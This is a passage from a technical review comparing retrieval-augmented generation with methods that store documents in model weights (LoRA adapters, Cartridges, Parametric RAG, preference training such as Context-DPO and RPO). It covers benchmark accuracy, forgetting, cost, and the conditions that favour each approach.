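| Document in the prompt | 87.4 | 82.5 | 56.7 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 73.6 |
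| Compaction, half size | 87.7 | 82.1 | 54.8 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 73.4 |
| Cartridge, half size | 81.1 | 78.6 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 75.8 | 70.6 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 74.3 | 64.5 |
| MLP adapter | 74.8 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 72.5 | 62.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 72.8 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 76.0 | 59.8 |

LoRA captured about four fifths of the gain from having the document in the prompt, far more than CPT did in the earlier studies. It came closest to matching the prompt on the support notes and fell furthest behind on the earnings reports, where a question may require finding two exact numbers in a table and doing a calculation. This fits Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab's finding that numbers are harder to teach than categories. Larger adapters helped only up to a point.

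Full fine-tuning has the most capacity to store a document but was the least accurate on average. It did worst where the format of the answer matters, as in FinQA, which requires a formula. Rakotonirina and colleagues attribute this to forgetting.

They also compared distillation with ordinary next-token training on the teacher's sampled answers, using LoRA and the same questions. Distillation averaged 64.6 and next-token training 60.9, with the largest difference on the earnings reports (49.0 against 41.3). These gains are similar in size to those Kujanpää and colleagues found, so the choice of loss matters, but a better loss closes only part of the gap between training on the documents and putting them in the prompt.

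#### Several documents

A real system has to find the document, and usually retrieves several in case the top result is wrong. It can concatenate documents or caches, but adapters all modify the same weights, so the researchers averaged the adapters of the retrieved documents. The next table shows LoRA's results on the two collections with the shortest documents.

| Setting | FinQA (%) | TechQA (%) |
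|---|---|---|
| No document | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| Right document in the prompt | 66.8 | 74.7 |
| Adapter for the right document | 49.0 | 74.3 |
| Adapter for the top search result | 34.5 | 57.4 |
| Average of the adapters for the top three results | 4.9 | 23.5 |
| One adapter trained on all documents | 13.0 | 40.0 |

Averaging three adapters left the model barely more accurate than it was without any document. On QuALITY, accuracy fell from 70.8 per cent with one retrieved document to 44.2 with ten search results, compared with 43.6 with no document. Dilution may be part of the cause, since the average keeps only a third of each adapter's change. Neither larger adapters nor three other merging methods helped. Those methods all came within about a point of the plain average when the system retrieved five documents. Compaction had a milder form of the same problem, with its score on LongHealth falling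 from 72.9 per cent with one search result to 56.3 with ten.

Cartridges were the only compressed method to match the documents themselves, and their score on LongHealth rose from 70.8 to 83.2 per cent as the number of search results increased from one to ten. The comparison with adapters isn't quite even, however, because the researchers trained the Cartridges for this test to work together but trained each LoRA adapter alone.

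The last row of the table is the most relevant to RLAG, because RLAG also stores a whole collection in one set of weights and uses no search at test time. On the support notes, an adapter for one known document captured 99 per cent of the benefit of having that document in the prompt, while the adapter for all 496 documents captured 35 per cent. On the earnings reports, the shares were 72 and 16 per cent. These collections contain about 750,000 and 390,000 tokens, compared with 51,500 in RLAG's current-events task. Good results on one document or a small collection are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work on a large one.

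Kujanpää and colleagues showed with prompt distillation that a joint adapter can do better than this, but their adapter was far larger and most of their questions could be answered with a single fact.

#### Forgetting

To measure forgetting, Rakotonirina and colleagues tested the adapted models on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), instruction following (IFEval) and general knowledge (MMLU). LoRA matched the original model at every rank. The largest MLP adapter cut the mathematics score from about 92 to about 60, and full fine-tuning also did severe damage. Compaction did no damage. Cartridges lost 6 per cent on average and 16 points on programming when heavily compressed.

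LoRA and the MLP adapters had similar numbers of trainable values, so the researchers conclude that the low-rank limit, rather than the small size of the update, protects the model. The finding applies to adapters that each hold one document. Kaplan and colleagues found that LoRA did not stop thousands of new facts from displacing old ones, so an adapter for a whole collection of documents may cause more forgetting.

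The ranking of Cartridges also depends on the model. On Google's Gemma 3 12B, with the right document given, they averaged 37.3 per cent, well behind LoRA at 50.8, compaction at 65.2 and the full text at 68.9. The Cartridges had damaged the model, cutting its mathematics score from 88.7 to 36.1. Therefore, only compaction and the full text did well on both models when the right document was known.

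#### Run-time cost

A model has to process a document in the prompt again for every question, and document length ranges from about 1,000 tokens for an earnings report to 11,700 for a patient record. When the knowledge is in LoRA weights, the model processes only the question. Loading ten Cartridges at a twentieth of the documents' length took 30 to 50 milliseconds, while processing the 120,000 tokens of text they replaced took 400 to 800 milliseconds.

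Rakotonirina and colleagues say that cutting the tokens tenfold cuts the computation about a hundredfold, because attention compares every token with every other. This holds only for very long prompts, because each layer also does work that grows in proportion to length. In a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, this work makes up most of the computation for short prompts. By the rough formula in the Parametric RAG paper below, a tenfold cut from 1,000 tokens reduces the computation about 12-fold, and a tenfold cut from 11,700 tokens reduces it about 30-fold. Servers can also save the ordinary KV cache of a popular document, which avoids much of the repeated computation without any training.

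### One adapter per document, merged at query time

The merging that failed in the Amazon tests comes from Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They keep the search step of RAG but replace the text with weights. Before anyone asks a question, the model rewrites each document once and writes three question-answer pairs about it. The researchers then train a LoRA adapter of rank 2 on this material, separately for each document. When a question arrives, a search picks the top three documents, and the system adds their adapters to the model,

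$$W'=W+\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{3}A_jB_j^{\top},$$

where $A_j$ and $B_j$ are the small matrices for document $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The model then answers the bare question, and the system removes the adapters again.

The training text joins the rewritten document $d$, a question $q$ and its answer $a$, and the loss covers every token. Since the document comes first, the loss splits into

$$-\log\pi(d)-\log\pi(q\mid d)-\log\pi(a\mid d,q).$$

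Parametric RAG's training signals include the two that RLAG reinforces, the probability of the document and the probability of the answer when the document is present. Parametric RAG has no counterpart to RLAG's naive term. It is therefore the closest published test of what training on those two signals can store in the weights, although each adapter is trained on its document only about three times.

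With Llama 3 8B, Parametric RAG scored higher than ordinary RAG on all four question sets that Su and colleagues tried. On HotpotQA, for example, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was 35.6, compared with 22.8 for ordinary RAG. Using the adapters and the retrieved text together raised the score to 45.6.

F1 penalises long answers, and Parametric RAG tends to give short ones. In *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about what the singer Tamar Braxton fractured in an accident. The reply "her nose" gets an F1 of 1.0, while a correct full sentence gets 0.33. They repeated the tests with a language model judging whether each reply contained the right answer, and it agreed with human judges on 96.7 per cent of 300 replies. They also wrote 600 questions about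 300 news articles from 2025, which the models could not have seen, and gave the models the right passages directly.

| Model | Questions | No documents (%) | Text (%) | Adapters (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Four older sets | 22.0 | 28.0 | 25.6 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Four older sets | 17.9 | 24.1 | 20.2 | 27.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four older sets | 27.9 | 31.3 | 33.3 | 34.4 |
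| Llama 3.2 1B | News from 2025 | 8.5 | 64.2 | 13.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | News from 2025 | 7.2 | 64.0 | 9.2 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | News from 2025 | 15.8 | 69.8 | 20.3 | 77.2 |

On news, the adapters alone added only 2 to 5 points, while the text added 54 to 57. Training used only three exposures and rank-2 adapters, so stronger training would probably store more. But the result is not evidence that predicting a document and answering with it in view is an efficient way to memorise it.

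Text and adapters together scored about 6 to 7 points higher than text alone on the news questions. Tang and colleagues argue that the adapters carry a rough idea of what the document is about, which helps the model find the relevant passage. Their control experiment only partly supports this. To test whether practice at answering questions was enough, they trained one general adapter on question-answer material from many documents and added it to ordinary RAG. On HotpotQA with the right passages given, the document-specific adapters still led by 4 to 7 points. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop set, the general adapter raised ordinary RAG with Qwen2.5 1.5B from 28.3 to 47.3 per cent, above the 40.0 for text with document-specific adapters. Some of the combined method's advantage there therefore came from question-answering skill, which one small adapter can teach without separate training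 for each document.

Adapters did make the model more robust to poor retrieval. When Tang and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with random ones, the adapters never lowered the model's score below what it got without documents, and text with adapters outperformed text alone at every level of noise.

Adapters take much more storage than text and save little time. Su and colleagues estimate that the adapter for one document takes 4.7 megabytes. For 21 million Wikipedia passages, the number Lewis and colleagues indexed for the original RAG, adapters would take about 100 terabytes, compared with roughly 13 gigabytes for the text. Su and colleagues suggest making adapters only for the few documents that people ask about often. They timed an answer at 2.34 seconds with adapters and 3.03 with text, but merging and loading the adapters took another 0.32 seconds, so the net saving was about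 12 per cent. Tang and colleagues report that a busy server would lose this saving because current software swaps adapters slowly.

### Preference training for reading documents

RLAG uses a preference loss to train a model not to need documents in its prompt. Other researchers use one to make a model better at using those documents. They start from the same pair of answers, one based on the documents and one from memory, but score both with the documents in the prompt.

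Some models ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in training. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) built a test called ConFiQA from altered facts. One context states that the footballer Bobby Moore, who was British, was a citizen of the United States. The preferred answer follows the context and the rejected one follows the real facts. Training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of single-fact questions answered according to the context from 35.8 to 69.7 per cent for Llama 3 8B and from 24.0 to 74.3 per cent for Qwen2 7B. SFT on the preferred answers alone hardly changed either model. The rejected answer therefore seems to matter when the aim is to override what a model learned in training.

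A model with this training will also follow a document that is wrong. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025), in *RPO*, short for Retrieval Preference Optimization, trained models to decide which source to trust. They collected questions where only one of the two answers was right, either the one given with the documents or the one given from memory, and preferred the right one. Write $\Delta(\cdot)$ for the change in log-probability from the reference model to the model in training, $D$ for the retrieved documents and $|D|$ for their length. RPO minimises $-\log\sigma(s)$ with

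$$s=\beta\left[\Delta(y_w\mid x,D)-\Delta(y_l\mid x,D)\pm\frac{1}{|D|}\Delta(D\mid x)\right].$$

The last term resembles RLAG's document term, with two differences. RPO scores the documents after the question, so the score depends on the question, whereas RLAG scores the documents alone. RPO's term also has a sign, which is positive if the documents led to the right answer and negative if they misled the model. Training with RPO therefore lowers the probability of misleading documents, while RLAG raises the probability of every passage it retrieves. Adding this sign to RLAG would require an answer key, which RPO already uses.

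With Llama 2 7B, RPO raised accuracy on PopQA from 48.8 to 55.8 per cent. Removing the document term turns the method into DPO, which scored 53.6. The term added between 1 and 6 points across four question sets. When all the retrieved documents were wrong, accuracy was 18.6 per cent with ordinary RAG, 19.3 after DPO and 23.5 after RPO. These tests always had documents in the prompt, so they do not show whether the term stores any knowledge in the weights. Yan and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions, one of the four sets, which may partly explain why RAG with Llama 2 improved most on that set.

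### Conditions that favour each approach

#### Size of the collection

A very small collection can go in the prompt, without search or training. The 51,500 tokens of RLAG's current-events task fit in the context windows of many current models, and a server can keep the text's KV cache ready. With a few hundred documents, training becomes feasible if the developer can generate enough questions to cover the text densely. Prompt distillation used about one question for every 8 to 12 tokens, which would mean roughly 9 million questions for RLAG's 93.1 million tokens of legal text. Indexing that much text for retrieval is routine, and adding a document to the index does not make the others harder to recall.

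#### Rate of change

To update a document in an index, an editor replaces it. With one adapter per document, the developer trains a new adapter, which Su and colleagues estimate takes as much computation as processing a text 12 times as long as the document. If one set of weights holds all the documents, a change requires another round of training, perhaps followed by a merge like IAR's to limit the damage. Old versions of a fact also persist in the weights, as Hou and colleagues' relapse rates showed. Weights suit material that no longer changes, such as a closed archive or the manual of a discontinued product.

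#### Quality of the search

Let $p$ be the share of questions for which the search finds the right document, $a_1$ the accuracy with that document, $a_0$ the accuracy without it and $a_w$ the accuracy of a trained model that uses no search. If wrong documents do no harm, RAG wins when

$$p>\frac{a_w-a_0}{a_1-a_0}.$$

This threshold is 35 per cent for the adapter trained on all the IBM support notes and 16 per cent for the earnings reports. The search in the Amazon tests found the right document among its top ten results about 95 per cent of the time, so retrieval is clearly better there, even if wrong documents do some harm. The threshold rises towards 100 per cent as training improves, so storing knowledge in the weights becomes attractive when dense training brings the model close to its open-book accuracy.

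Storing knowledge in the weights also becomes attractive when search fails. Standard search methods mostly failed to find the annotated passages behind the bar exam questions. A developer could pay experts to match passages with training questions once, as law students did for that dataset, and train on the result. RLAG used such passages on law, but its lead there was too small to show that this works.

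#### Latency and number of questions

Storing knowledge in the weights makes each answer faster, but training saves computation overall only after many questions. At the speed Rakotonirina and colleagues measured, processing 1,000 tokens of retrieved text takes roughly 3 to 7 milliseconds of GPU time. RLAG's training on current events took 8 GPU hours, enough to process 1,000 tokens for each of some 4 to 9 million questions. This estimate ignores the search itself and differences in hardware, but the number of questions is so large that saving computation is rarely a good reason to train on a small collection. It is a better reason when documents are long, questions are very frequent, or a device has too little memory for long prompts.

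#### Need for sources

With retrieval, a system can cite the passage it used. A model that answers from its weights can still name a source, but nothing in the computation ties the answer to that source, so the user would have to find the text and compare them. Rakotonirina and colleagues point out that trained caches, like weights, are harder to inspect than a passage of text. In medicine or law, where readers need to verify claims, a developer who trains documents into the weights will usually have to keep the search as well. The developer then needs to test the trained model with the documents in its prompt, because CPT lowered accuracy on new events in that setting for all three of Ovadia and colleagues' models.
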